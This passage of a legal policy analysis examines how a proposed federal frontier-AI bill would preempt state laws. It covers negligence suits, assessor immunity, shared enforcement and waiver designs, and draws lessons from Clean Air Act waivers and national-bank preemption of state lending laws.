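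In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticide labels and overturned Durnell's award. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that his claim would have imposed a labelling requirement beyond the federal ones. Federal law required Monsanto to use the label the EPA had approved, so the company could not add a cancer warning on its own. The Court distinguished *Bates*, the peanut farmers' case, because the EPA reviews safety warnings but did not review the effectiveness claims at issue in *Bates*.

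### Would a negligence verdict be a "requirement"?

Suppose a model helps an attacker poison a water supply, and a jury finds the developer negligent for testing the model inadequately. The bar in section 9(b) applies to any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". The developer would cite *Durnell* and *Riegel* to argue that the duty behind the verdict is such a requirement.

That argument is plausible. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a clause barring a state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not cover lawsuits, but section 9(b) adds "other requirement". The developer would still have to show that the obligation was new and that it concerned disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The duty to take reasonable care is far older than AI, and a finding that the developer should have run more tests of its own concerns none of those three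 subjects.

Other theories of negligence would be riskier for the injured person. A claim that the developer should have hired outside testers would be closer to the auditing subject. A claim that it should have warned the public about the model's dangers would be close to the transparency subject, which includes disclosure to any "member of the public".

The exception for generally applicable laws should protect all these claims, because negligence law applies to everyone. *Montgomery* supports that reading. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer, and he sued the broker that had hired the trucking company despite the company's poor safety rating. A federal statute preempted many state trucking laws but preserved states' authority over motor vehicle safety. All nine justices agreed that this authority included common-law duties, so his claim could proceed.

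Any negligence verdict applies a general duty to particular facts. If a developer could defeat the exception by arguing that the verdict in effect sets a special testing rule for frontier models, the exception would protect very few lawsuits.

Implied preemption is a bigger threat, because the list in section 9(c) does not rule it out. A developer could argue that a licensed assessor had found its safeguards acceptable and that a jury should not overrule the federal scheme. The injured person would have a good answer under *Wyeth*, since nothing in the bill stops a developer from doing more tests than the assessor recommended. The developer would have a stronger argument if the Commerce Department had ordered it to use a particular safeguard and the lawsuit claimed that it should have used a different one.

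Silence about lawsuits makes such disputes likely. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* warned that the 2025 moratorium would block wrongful-death suits involving AI. Singer (2025), in *Bipartisan coalition of state AGs oppose federal effort to block state AI*, thought the same proposal did not appear intended to affect neutral laws of general applicability. If Congress wants to preserve injury suits, it could write:

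> Nothing in this Act, and no assessment or order made under it, preempts, expressly or by implication, a claim against a developer under State law for death, injury or property damage.

Congress might want an exception for cases where a federal order forbade the safeguard that the injured person says was missing. Otherwise a developer could owe damages for obeying the order.

### Immunity for licensed assessors

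The bill is much clearer about the independent verification organizations that would assess very large developers. Section 5(q) makes an organization immune from federal and state claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, if it held a federal licence at the time. This immunity displaces state law, although section 9 does not mention it.

The one exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the organization must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing it had no justification and disregarding an obvious risk. A victim would have to prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court, and could not demand documents until the organization had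 a chance to seek dismissal. An organization that followed the bill's rules and Commerce's guidance would win automatically.

The exception does not cover property damage. If a careless assessor approved a model that then destroyed $2 billion of a city's equipment, the city could not sue the assessor. The 2005 law created a fund to compensate people injured by the products it protects, but the July bill has no such fund.

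Immunity could also reduce what victims recover from developers, because some states let juries assign part of the blame to someone the victim cannot sue. If a jury put a victim's loss at $10 million and assigned 30% of the blame to the immune assessor, the developer might owe only $7 million.

The case for giving assessors immunity is that few organizations would accept work that exposed them to claims far larger than their fees. Congress could address that concern by capping assessors' liability and requiring them to carry insurance. Under the bill as written, a careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence. The auditors who check whether large developers follow their own frameworks would have no immunity, although their job is narrower.

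### How a state would enforce the federal rules

The July bill would let states help enforce the federal duties, even where it displaced duties set by state law. A state attorney general would first have to opt in, so Congress would not be giving orders to a state.

A state that opted in under section 4 would receive developers' incident reports and their regular summaries of risks from internal use. Developers would also have to send it redacted audit reports. A separate opt-in under section 5 would cover licensed assessors' reports and any violations they refer for enforcement. If a state thought a developer had removed too much from an assessment, it could ask the Under Secretary for AI Security to review the redactions within 30 days.

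Both opt-ins depend on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but doesn't have to. An administration that disliked state enforcement could delay the regulations, and developers would argue that no state could opt in or sue without them. A state could reply that the statute itself gives it the right to opt in. Congress should resolve this by setting a deadline for the regulations and letting states opt in by letter if the Under Secretary misses it.

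Once it had opted in, a state could sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. It would have to send its complaint to the US attorney general before filing or, if that was not feasible, when it filed. For violations of section 4, it would also have to send a copy to the Under Secretary. The US attorney general could then join the case, argue any point and appeal.

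Suppose Alder, the fictional start-up, hides the theft of its model weights for 60 days after the reporting deadline. California learns of it from an employee and prepares to sue for the maximum of $60 million. The table shows how the federal response would affect California's case.

| What the US attorney general does | Effect on California's case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | California can proceed |
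| Joins California's case | California can proceed, but may face federal opposition |
| Sues Alder first over the same violations | California cannot sue over them until the federal case ends |
| Sues after California over the same violations | The court must pause California's case on those violations |
| Drops the federal case without a binding decision on the merits | California can sue or resume its case |
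| Accepts $500,000 in a binding final settlement | California probably loses its claim for those violations |

A weak federal case could therefore do more damage than no case. The US attorney general could file late, ask for little and proceed slowly while California waited. The bill sets no minimum penalty and no deadline for finishing the federal case, and it gives California no express right to join. The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft had a similar feature.

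The state must yield only on violations that the federal complaint includes. If the US attorney general sued over the hidden theft, California could still sue over a safety test that Alder had promised and skipped. The bill also contains a drafting error that could help the states. The clause in section 4 that bars a new state suit refers to federal cases, but it cites the subparagraph for state cases. California could argue that the bar therefore never applies, but a court would probably correct the obvious mistake, especially because the matching clause in section 5 cites the right subparagraph.

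Congress could let the federal government lead enforcement without letting a token federal case shield a developer from state suits. It could pause a state suit for six months, then let it resume unless a judge found that the federal case was making reasonable progress. It could also require the judge to hear the state's objections before approving a federal settlement. Developers would reasonably want to avoid paying twice for the same violation, so the judge could subtract one penalty from the other.

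### The record in children's online privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which restricts how websites collect personal information from children under 13, uses a similar system. The FTC enforces it, and state attorneys general can also sue after notifying the commission. While an FTC case is pending, states cannot start a case against the same defendant for the same violation, but the act does not pause a state case already under way.

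States have used this power against large companies, both with the federal government and without it. In 2018, New York obtained $4.95 million from the company formerly called AOL. In 2019, New York and the FTC jointly secured $170 million from Google and YouTube, of which New York received $34 million. In 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, partly under the children's privacy act.

They are weaker evidence for frontier AI. State investigators can visit a website and see what information it collects, but most frontier violations would happen inside the company. States would depend on whistleblowers, on developers' reports, and on how quickly Commerce passed those reports along.

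The July bill also offers states fewer remedies. The children's privacy act lets them seek compensation for their residents, as would the U.S. House's *Safer GAMING Act* (2025), a bill about online games. The July bill would let states seek only penalties and injunctions, and it does not specify whether a state would keep the penalties it won. An attorney general with a small staff might hesitate to spend years on a case if the money could go to the US Treasury.

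### Emergency orders and the states

Under Section 8, federal officials, including the president, can restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders. The section does not mention the states, and neither does the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which refers only to "any federal actor".

If the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could act on the same ground, but a state might ask a judge to stop the developer under its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the public. Section 9 should not bar the suit, because public nuisance law is generally applicable and an order to switch off a model is not a disclosure, audit or reporting duty.

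The developer would argue that a state order would obstruct a federal scheme in which one official decides and one federal court in Washington reviews the decision. That argument would be strongest if the Secretary had examined the same danger and decided against an order. A state could reply that Congress restricted federal officials explicitly and could easily have restricted states too. It is hard to predict which side would win. *Durnell* noted that states can ban a pesticide outright, but the pesticide statute expressly leaves the sale and use of pesticides to the states. The July bill has no equivalent sentence about frontier models.

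States would also have little part in federal emergency orders. Only the US attorney general could enforce one, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A provisional order could last 45 days, and during that time a state's emergency agency might not know that federal officials considered a model dangerous enough to suspend.

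Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to notify designated state emergency officials at the same time as the congressional committees. If Congress wants the power of emergency suspension to be exclusively federal, it should say so in section 8 and specify whether state courts can still order a developer to stop a dangerous activity.

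## Waivers and federal-equivalence clauses

When Congress displaces state law, it can still let a federal official approve particular state rules by granting waivers. Federal law then acts as a ceiling on state rules if the official rarely grants waivers, and as something close to a floor if the official must grant nearly all of them, though states still have to wait for approval. The July bill has no waiver for states, so anyone who wanted to add one would have to borrow the design from another field. The best-documented model is the law on car emissions.

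### How California's waiver works

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own emission standards for new vehicles. Section 209(b), in the U.S. Code's *State standards*, then requires the EPA to waive the ban for any state that had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966. Only California had.

California makes the first finding itself. It must conclude that its standards, taken together ("in the aggregate"), protect the public at least as well as the federal ones do. The EPA must offer a public hearing and then grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

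- California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it had no reasonable basis.
- California does not need the standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a) of the act, usually because carmakers lack the technology or the time to comply.

The EPA therefore has no general power to refuse a standard just because it would have chosen a different one. The words "in the aggregate" also let California set a looser limit on one pollutant if its limits on others more than make up for it. Congress added those words in 1977. The earlier text referred only to state standards "more stringent" than the federal ones.

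The act also protects carmakers. A car that meets California's standards under a waiver counts as meeting the federal ones, so no car has to meet both. Section 177, codified as *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, lets other states with federally approved clean-air plans copy California's standards. These states must adopt identical standards at least two years before the model year begins, and they may not do anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle". Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, rather than a different set in each state.

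A state that copies California's standards doesn't need the EPA's approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), 17 states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of them. Together with California, they accounted for about 40% of new light-duty vehicle registrations.

Congress excluded a few subjects from the waiver scheme. No state, not even California, may set emission standards for new locomotives or for new farm and construction engines under 175 horsepower.

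### Four decades of approvals

California has made more than 100 waiver requests since 1967, and the Congressional Research Service counts only one refusal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found a more mixed record. Its *Clean Air Act* (2009) counts about 42 waivers that the EPA had granted in full and about nine in part.

When the EPA held back part of a waiver, it was usually because carmakers needed more time. In 1975, for example, it refused to let California apply a new fuel vapour limit to 1977 models but allowed it for 1978 models. Carmakers could also go to court. In *American Motors Corporation v. Blum* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979), a federal appeals court reversed part of a waiver because small manufacturers were entitled to two more years. The EPA could resolve these practical disputes by moving a date.

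The act's worst omission is a deadline for the EPA to decide waiver requests. The EPA decided the 1975 request in under three months, but took five years to decide a 1997 request about vapour from refuelling and almost three to decide a 2022 request about heavy trucks. California cannot enforce a standard until it has the waiver, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, California withdrew a request about truck fleets that the EPA had left undecided for 14 months.

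### What California "needs"

The routine broke down over greenhouse gases. In December 2005 California asked for a waiver to limit them, and over the next seventeen years the EPA reversed its position on the same sentence of the statute three times.

| Year | What the EPA did | How it read "compelling and extraordinary conditions" |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Refused the waiver | The conditions must be local, and greenhouse gases spread evenly around the world |
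| 2009 | Reversed itself and granted the waiver | California need only show that it needs its vehicle programme as a whole |
| 2019 | Withdrew a later waiver, granted in 2013 | California must need the particular standard, to deal with a problem particular to the state |
| 2022 | Restored the 2013 waiver | California needs its programme as a whole, and climate change harms the state in particular ways anyway |

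Each change followed a change of president. Both readings are possible, since "such State standards" could refer to one set of standards or all of them. The reading that favours California fits better with the rest of section 209(b), where the state judges its standards "in the aggregate". But an agency can reverse the test after each election, which makes it a poor basis for planning a factory or writing a state law.

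The 2019 withdrawal was the first in the waiver's history. The California Air Resources Board's *California & the Waiver* (2019) argued that the act has no process for revoking a waiver, and that this makes sense because governments and companies rely on waivers for years. The EPA largely agreed in 2022, concluding that it had only limited power to revoke one. Until then, the withdrawal also removed the legal basis for greenhouse-gas standards in 14 other states and the District of Columbia. States that copy California's standards do not have to apply for a waiver, but they lose those standards whenever California does.

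In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the restored waiver. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* that fuel producers could challenge the waiver in court, but it did not decide whether the EPA had been right to restore it.

### Congress cancels three waivers

By then Congress had found another way to remove waivers. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 allows Congress to cancel a recent agency rule if both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority. In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers for cars and heavy trucks that the Biden administration had granted.

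GAO had concluded in 2023 that the act does not cover a California waiver, because a waiver is an order about one state rather than a rule. It repeated this in March 2025, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reportedly agreed in April. The House still passed all three resolutions on 30 April and 1 May, and the Senate followed on 22 May. President Trump signed them on 12 June.

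California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had used the wrong procedure. Their case is difficult because the Congressional Review Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The act also stops an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. So although a later EPA reversed the 2019 withdrawal, a future one would have much more trouble undoing the 2025 resolutions.

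The resolutions led to a second dispute. In 2023, several truck makers had agreed with California to follow its standards whatever happened to the waivers. In August 2025, they sued to get out of the agreement, and the Justice Department joined them.

A drafter could write that an AI waiver is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This would help a little, but GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had already said that California's waivers were not rules under the Act, and Congress used the Act to overturn them anyway. No clause can stop a later Congress and president from repealing a waiver by ordinary legislation, so a drafter can at most make them use that procedure, which is subject to the filibuster.

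### When the federal government redefines the harm

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from new vehicles endanger public health and welfare. It reasoned mainly that the Clean Air Act deals with pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not with the global climate. The repeal also ended the federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, which depended on the finding.

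After the repeal, states can argue that if the act does not cover greenhouse gases, neither does its ban on state standards. The EPA answers that section 209(a) covers "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, whether or not the federal government regulates the gas. The EPA has the better argument on the wording, because the ban applies to vehicles "subject to this part", and cars' other emissions still make them subject to it.

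The federal government has no limit, and no state may set one without a waiver. California could apply for one, since any limit would be more protective than none. But an EPA that thinks the climate is outside the act would presumably refuse on the ground that California does not need the standard. The same view of what counts as harm would then have removed the federal rule and blocked the state one.

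The repeal may also help some opponents of the fossil-fuel industry. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out federal common-law lawsuits over greenhouse gas emissions because Congress had given the EPA power to regulate those emissions. If the EPA has no such power, that reason for barring such lawsuits is weaker.

A federal AI law could run into the same problem. Suppose a future Under Secretary for AI Security decided that loss of control was not a "foreseeable and material" risk, the phrase in the July bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and dropped it from the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. States would argue that they could now regulate loss of control themselves. Developers would reply that it was still part of a covered subject. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that ends the bar on state rules about a kind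 of harm if a federal official decides that the federal duties do not cover it.

### Medical devices and hazardous cargo

Two other federal statutes let any state apply for an exemption, but give the agency more freedom to refuse.

Under section 521(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may exempt a state's medical device requirement from federal preemption if it is stricter than the federal requirement. The FDA may also exempt a requirement that compelling local conditions make necessary, as long as a company can comply without breaking federal law. The FDA can refuse an exemption even if the state meets the test. Most of its decisions have concerned state rules on selling hearing aids.

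The federal law on transporting hazardous materials, 49 U.S.C. 5125, requires state rules on subjects such as labelling, shipping papers and the reporting of spills to be substantively the same as the federal ones. A state can ask the Department of Transportation to waive preemption for a rule that the state admits is preempted. The department may grant the waiver if the rule protects the public at least as well as federal law and does not unreasonably burden commerce.

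| | Car emissions | Medical devices | Hazardous cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | California | Any state or local government | Any state, local government or tribe |
| If the applicant meets the test | The agency must agree | The agency may agree | The agency may agree |
| Must the state show a special local need? | Yes, though the EPA has disagreed with itself about what this means | Not if the rule is stricter than the federal one | No |
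| Can other states copy without applying? | Yes, if the rule is identical | No | No |

The hazardous-materials law also has a procedure that would suit AI well. Before anyone argues about a waiver, a state or an affected company can ask the department to decide whether federal law preempts the state rule. The applicant cannot take the same question to court until the department decides or 180 days pass. The July bill leaves many questions about preemption open, including the meaning of "new" obligations, and a state would benefit from an answer before spending a year preparing a waiver petition it might not need.

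The department's test is less attractive. "Unreasonable burden on commerce" invites officials to weigh the value of a state's safety rule against a company's costs. With AI, they would mostly be guessing at that value, so an official who disliked state rules could always find the burden unreasonable.

### When a state yields by choice

Under a federal-equivalence clause, the state judges the federal rule, rather than the other way around. If the state decides the federal rule is good enough, a company can follow it instead of the state rule.

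SB 53 has a federal-equivalence clause for incident reports only. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then comply with SB 53's reporting section by telling the office that it will follow the federal standard and then following it. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53, so California can still seek a penalty. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach.

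No state appears to have used its clause. The states have little to designate because Congress has not created a federal duty to report AI incidents. But California's clause also covers guidance documents, so a good voluntary federal standard could qualify if a developer chose to follow it.

The states might have judged the June draft differently. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, its 15-day deadline for reporting an incident matches California's but is too slow for New York and Illinois. The draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, so even California might have found it too weak. The July bill's 72-hour deadline and wider list of incidents should satisfy all three states. But if section 9(b) displaced the state duties, the equivalence clauses would have no duties to apply to. These clauses are useful only if the federal standard is a floor or preempts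 nothing.

California's drafters also accepted that the state might not receive a copy of the report, because their clause does not require the federal rule to provide for one. If the office designated the July bill's rule, the office would have to rely on the state's attorney general to opt in and pass reports on. A state could avoid this problem by requiring a copy as a condition of using the federal route.

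California has tried something similar with cars. As part of a 2009 deal with the Obama administration and carmakers, it agreed to treat cars that met the federal greenhouse-gas standards as meeting its own. It renewed the offer for later models on condition that the federal standards kept their promised benefits. In 2018, as the Trump administration prepared to weaken those standards, California changed its rules so that only cars meeting the original federal standards would qualify. The offer let carmakers build a single national fleet for as long as the federal standards stayed strict. An equivalence clause can probably do no more than simplify compliance while the two governments agree, since it does not bind the state once they disagree.

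### Waivers for companies

Some proposals use "waiver" to mean something quite different. The SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would let a company ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that impeded an AI product. The waiver would last two years, and the company could apply to renew it. It would exempt the company from a federal rule without changing state law, whereas a Clean Air Act waiver exempts a state from a federal ban.

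If Congress passed both the SANDBOX Act and the July bill, a developer could obtain a waiver from Commerce's minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Section 9(b) would still bar states from imposing new requirements, so nobody could hold that developer to a minimum standard. Congress could prevent this by excluding frontier safety rules from the SANDBOX Act or by reviving a state duty for any company that obtains a waiver from the federal one.

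### Choices for an AI waiver

Seven choices would decide whether a waiver in a frontier AI law worked more like a ceiling or more like a floor.

| Choice | Closer to a ceiling | Closer to a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Only states with frontier laws on a fixed date | Any state |
| Test | The state must prove a special local need | The state's own finding stands unless it is unreasonable |
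| Who decides | An official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | An independent panel or a court |
| Deadline | None | 180 days from filing |
| If the deadline passes | The ban continues | The waiver takes effect |
| Review by courts | Judges defer to a refusal | The official must prove the ground for refusal |
| Other states | Each must apply | Any state may adopt the identical rule |

A fixed date like the one in the Clean Air Act would allow only California, New York and Illinois to apply for waivers. Other states would object that Congress was treating them as less than equal, though the appeals court rejected a similar argument in the 2024 case about California's waiver. Even so, Congress has little reason to repeat the restriction. California had a special claim in 1967 because it had regulated cars first and had unusually bad air. The three states with frontier AI laws were first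 by only a year or two, and their residents are in no more danger from a model than people in other states.

The Clean Air Act's test would not work for AI, because a state could never show that a frontier model threatened it more than its neighbours when the same model is available everywhere. The EPA's 2008 reasoning about gases that spread evenly around the world would defeat every AI petition. A better test would let the state's finding stand unless the official deciding the petition showed that the rule would make it impossible to comply with federal law, reveal information useful to attackers, or give developers too little time. If developers need more time, the remedy should be a later start date, as it usually was for cars.

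An official would also need a way to handle a shortage of auditors. Illinois cannot sensibly require every developer to hire a qualified expert if only two exist. The EPA dealt with a similar problem in 2006 by approving California's zero-emission rules only through model year 2011, because it doubted that fuel cells would be ready for later models.

One state's waiver would reach further for AI than for cars. A carmaker can ship one version of a car to California and another to Texas, and in 1973 the EPA set a stricter interim standard for cars going to California. A developer usually releases one model nationwide. If Illinois won a waiver for a test before release, the developer would have to run that test whether or not any other state copied the rule. The rule would in practice be national, so companies would fight the first petition as if it were for a national rule. Letting other states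 adopt only identical copies would still help companies, because it would prevent slightly different versions of the same test.

The July bill already contains a template for deadlines, although it covers disputes with developers. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model with a provisional order, the developer can demand a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer can also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the developer challenges an order in court, the judge must set a schedule within 10 days. A state that wants to enforce its own safety law could reasonably ask for similar treatment, with longer periods because a state rule is rarely an emergency.

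The most effective protection against a hostile official is to treat a state's application as approved if the official does not respond by the deadline, as the 2016 chemicals law does for some applications. A badly drafted state rule could then take effect because a federal office was short of staff. To address this risk, Congress could let the official ask a court to suspend such a rule after the deadline if the official proves that it would cause serious harm.

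### A petition from Illinois

Suppose Congress passes a version of the July bill on 1 March 2027 that clearly covers state testing rules but allows waivers. In May, Illinois enacts a law, effective 1 January 2029, requiring every large frontier developer to have outside experts test each new model before release to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The law would require more of Birch, the invented retail group, than the federal rules, under which Birch would owe no audit. It would also require more of the largest AI companies, because their federal assessors would report at least every six months but would not have to test each model before release.

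In the table, Illinois files its petition on 1 June 2027. The table compares a waiver process with strong protections for states to one that copies the Clean Air Act and is run by an official who wants the petition to fail.

| Date | With a deadline and approval by silence | With the Clean Air Act's terms and a hostile official |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Illinois files its finding and the 180 days begin | Illinois files its finding |
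| 15 June 2027 | The official must publish the petition | Nothing happens |
| 30 July 2027 | Public comments close | The official calls the petition incomplete and asks for data on costs |
| 28 November 2027 | The official must have decided, or the waiver takes effect | The official asks for more data |
| 27 January 2028 | Last day for a developer to challenge the waiver in court | Nothing happens |
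| June 2028 | Developers prepare for the tests | The official opens a public comment period |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois begins to enforce its law | The law's start date passes and Illinois cannot enforce it |
| 16 January 2029 | Enforcement continues | The official refuses, because the danger is not particular to Illinois |

The hostile official in the right-hand column can hold up the waiver without breaking the law. Illinois could sue over the delay in 2028, but a court would probably only order the official to decide, and the official would then refuse. Illinois could challenge the refusal, but a judge who deferred to the agency might find the reason adequate, since the EPA gave a similar one in 2008. If a more sympathetic administration took office on 20 January 2029, it could reconsider the petition, but after a new notice and hearing Illinois might not get its waiver until 2030. By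 then developers would have released several generations of models without the test.

An official could also try to obstruct the stronger version. The official could write regulations that define a "complete" petition so strictly that the 180 days never began, so Congress should start the period when the state files. The official could also refuse on the last day for a weak reason, and should therefore have to prove that reason to a court without deference. Leaving the job of Under Secretary vacant would not stop the waiver from taking effect.

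The official might instead approve the petition in 2027 and revoke the approval in 2029, as the EPA did with California. The statute should say whether that is possible. A sensible rule would allow revocation only if the official proved that one of the original grounds for refusal now applied, and would give developers and states at least a year's notice. The statute should also protect a waived rule from implied preemption. Otherwise Commerce could issue a weaker testing rule, and a developer could argue that the Illinois test obstructed the federal one.

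## How earlier federal-state divisions held or broke

California had been getting waivers for its car standards for more than half a century when Congress cancelled three of them in 2025. The federal government and the states have also divided authority over banking, chemicals and nuclear power. Economists have measured what happened in banking when the states lost some of their authority.

### National banks and state lending laws

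A US bank can get its charter from a state or from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC supervises the banks it charters, called national banks, but for a long time they also had to obey many state laws.

In 1994 Congress restricted abusive terms on very expensive home loans. The law covered only about 1% of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, according to *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016). North Carolina passed a much broader law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. These laws targeted practices such as exorbitant fees, penalties for early repayment, and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay.

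The OCC sided with the banks. In August 2003 it declared one national bank exempt from Georgia's law, and in January 2004 it issued a general rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), that displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's use of its federal powers. Almost any lending law does at least one of those things. The OCC argued, much as AI companies do now, that banks with customers in several states faced uncertain risks and extra costs in complying with each state's rules.

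The rule replaced the state laws with two federal standards. National banks could not make consumer loans based mainly on what they would recover by foreclosing, and they could not use unfair or deceptive practices. Consumer groups called these standards too weak, and state attorneys general told the OCC that it had no authority to issue the rule.

A companion rule limited the states' power to inspect national banks and enforce laws against them. The OCC's *Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004) explained that both rules also covered the banks' subsidiaries. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Michigan could not license or inspect a national bank's mortgage subsidiary, even though the subsidiary was an ordinary state corporation. Two years later, after the mortgage market had collapsed, the Court restored some state power in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*.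 It ruled 5–4 that state attorneys general could sue national banks under state laws that remained valid, though they could not demand a bank's records on their own authority.

### What the 2004 rule did to mortgages

The OCC's rule freed national banks from state lending laws but left independent mortgage companies bound by them. It also made little difference in states without strong lending laws. Economists could therefore compare the lenders and states the rule affected with those it did not.

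In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) studied about 1.1 million loans, mostly to riskier borrowers, that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and then sold to investors. They followed the loans from December 2006 to December 2008 and counted a default when a borrower fell at least 90 days behind. They adjusted for credit scores, debt, local house prices and unemployment.

The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rule, the odds of default on national banks' loans were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterwards they were only 14% lower. The ratio of the odds in strong-law states to the odds elsewhere had risen from 0.65 to 0.86, an increase of about 32%. Independent companies' loans had also got worse in the states with strong laws, which suggests that part of the rise came from the market. After removing that part, Ding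 and colleagues attributed a 20% increase in the odds of default to preemption.

Ding and colleagues found little or no effect elsewhere. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the increase was about 1% for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. National banks did no worse than the independent companies on loans to buy homes. They suggest that state laws were stricter about refinancing, which would explain the result for home purchases but not for adjustable-rate refinancing. Their sample left out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that had ended before December 2006, including early defaults.

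Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties rather than individual loans, using the share of each county's home-purchase loans that came from national banks in 2003. If the OCC's rule increased lending, lending should have grown most where that share was high and the state had a strict lending law. In states with such laws, annual lending rose 11% to 15% more in the tenth of counties where national banks had the largest share than in the tenth where they had the smallest. In states without such laws, the share made no significant difference. The result held when they compared neighbourhoods close to state borders.

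At first, each 10% increase in lending raised annual growth in house prices by about 3.3 percentage points and employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants by about 2%. Serious late payments also fell by about 30% in the counties where national banks were strongest, compared with those where they were weakest, probably because easy credit let struggling borrowers keep up. When the housing market fell, late payments in the same counties rose by about 30%, and house prices and employment fell further than elsewhere.

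Anyone who judged the rule in 2006 would have seen more jobs and fewer missed payments. Congress could make the same mistake with AI if it took a few quiet years after preemption as proof that the states' rules were unnecessary.

Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the bust than for the boom, because the rule changed only at the start of the boom. They estimate that the expansion of credit explains 17% to 30% of the national cycle in house prices. This range should not be read as the share due to preemption, because the lower figure counts all growth in subprime lending, whatever caused it, and both figures assume that local effects hold nationwide.

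A follow-up paper, *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016), found that the rule also affected lenders it did not cover. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their rivals made more loans with risky features that state laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. Some of the worsening that Ding and colleagues attributed to the market may therefore have come from the rule, in which case their 20% estimate is too low.

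Together, the studies are good evidence that the state laws had restrained risky lending and that removing them mattered. But the OCC replaced detailed state rules with two general standards, so the studies are not evidence against every federal ceiling. A ceiling as strict as the state laws might have done no harm.

### Congress narrows the OCC's power

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, made it harder to preempt state consumer finance laws. Under section 1044 (as codified, on GovInfo), such a law is preempted "only if" it discriminates against national banks, "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or is preempted by another federal law. The OCC can still preempt state laws, but only case by case, and courts must weigh its reasoning instead of simply deferring to it. The act also ended preemption for banks' subsidiaries, which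 undid *Watters*.

Congress replaced the OCC's broad rule after six years, and sixteen years later banks and states are still fighting over what "significantly interferes" means.

The main case concerns escrow accounts, where borrowers deposit money in advance for property taxes and insurance. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on that money. Borrowers sued Bank of America for not paying it, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the bank, reasoning that the state law would exert control over a banking power. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to compare the law's practical effect with those of laws in earlier cases.

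In May 2026 the appeals court ruled for the bank again, 2-1, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Second Circuit rules NBA preempts New York’s IOE law* (2026). The dissenting judge, Myrna Pérez, called the majority's approach "just a relabeling of the rejected control test", according to Mondaq's *Round Two In Cantero* (2026). Another appeals court had already upheld a very similar Rhode Island law, so national banks must now obey Rhode Island's law but not New York's.

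The OCC has returned to something like its old position. In May 2026 it finalised rules declaring that federal law preempts some state laws on escrow interest. Critics say the OCC is reviving an approach that Congress curtailed (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). Ten states have asked a federal court to stop the rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). On 5 October the Supreme Court asked the Justice Department for its views on three escrow cases. *Supreme Court Takes Next Step Toward Resolving National Bank Act Preemption Split* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets the request as a strong sign that the justices may take up the preemption question again.

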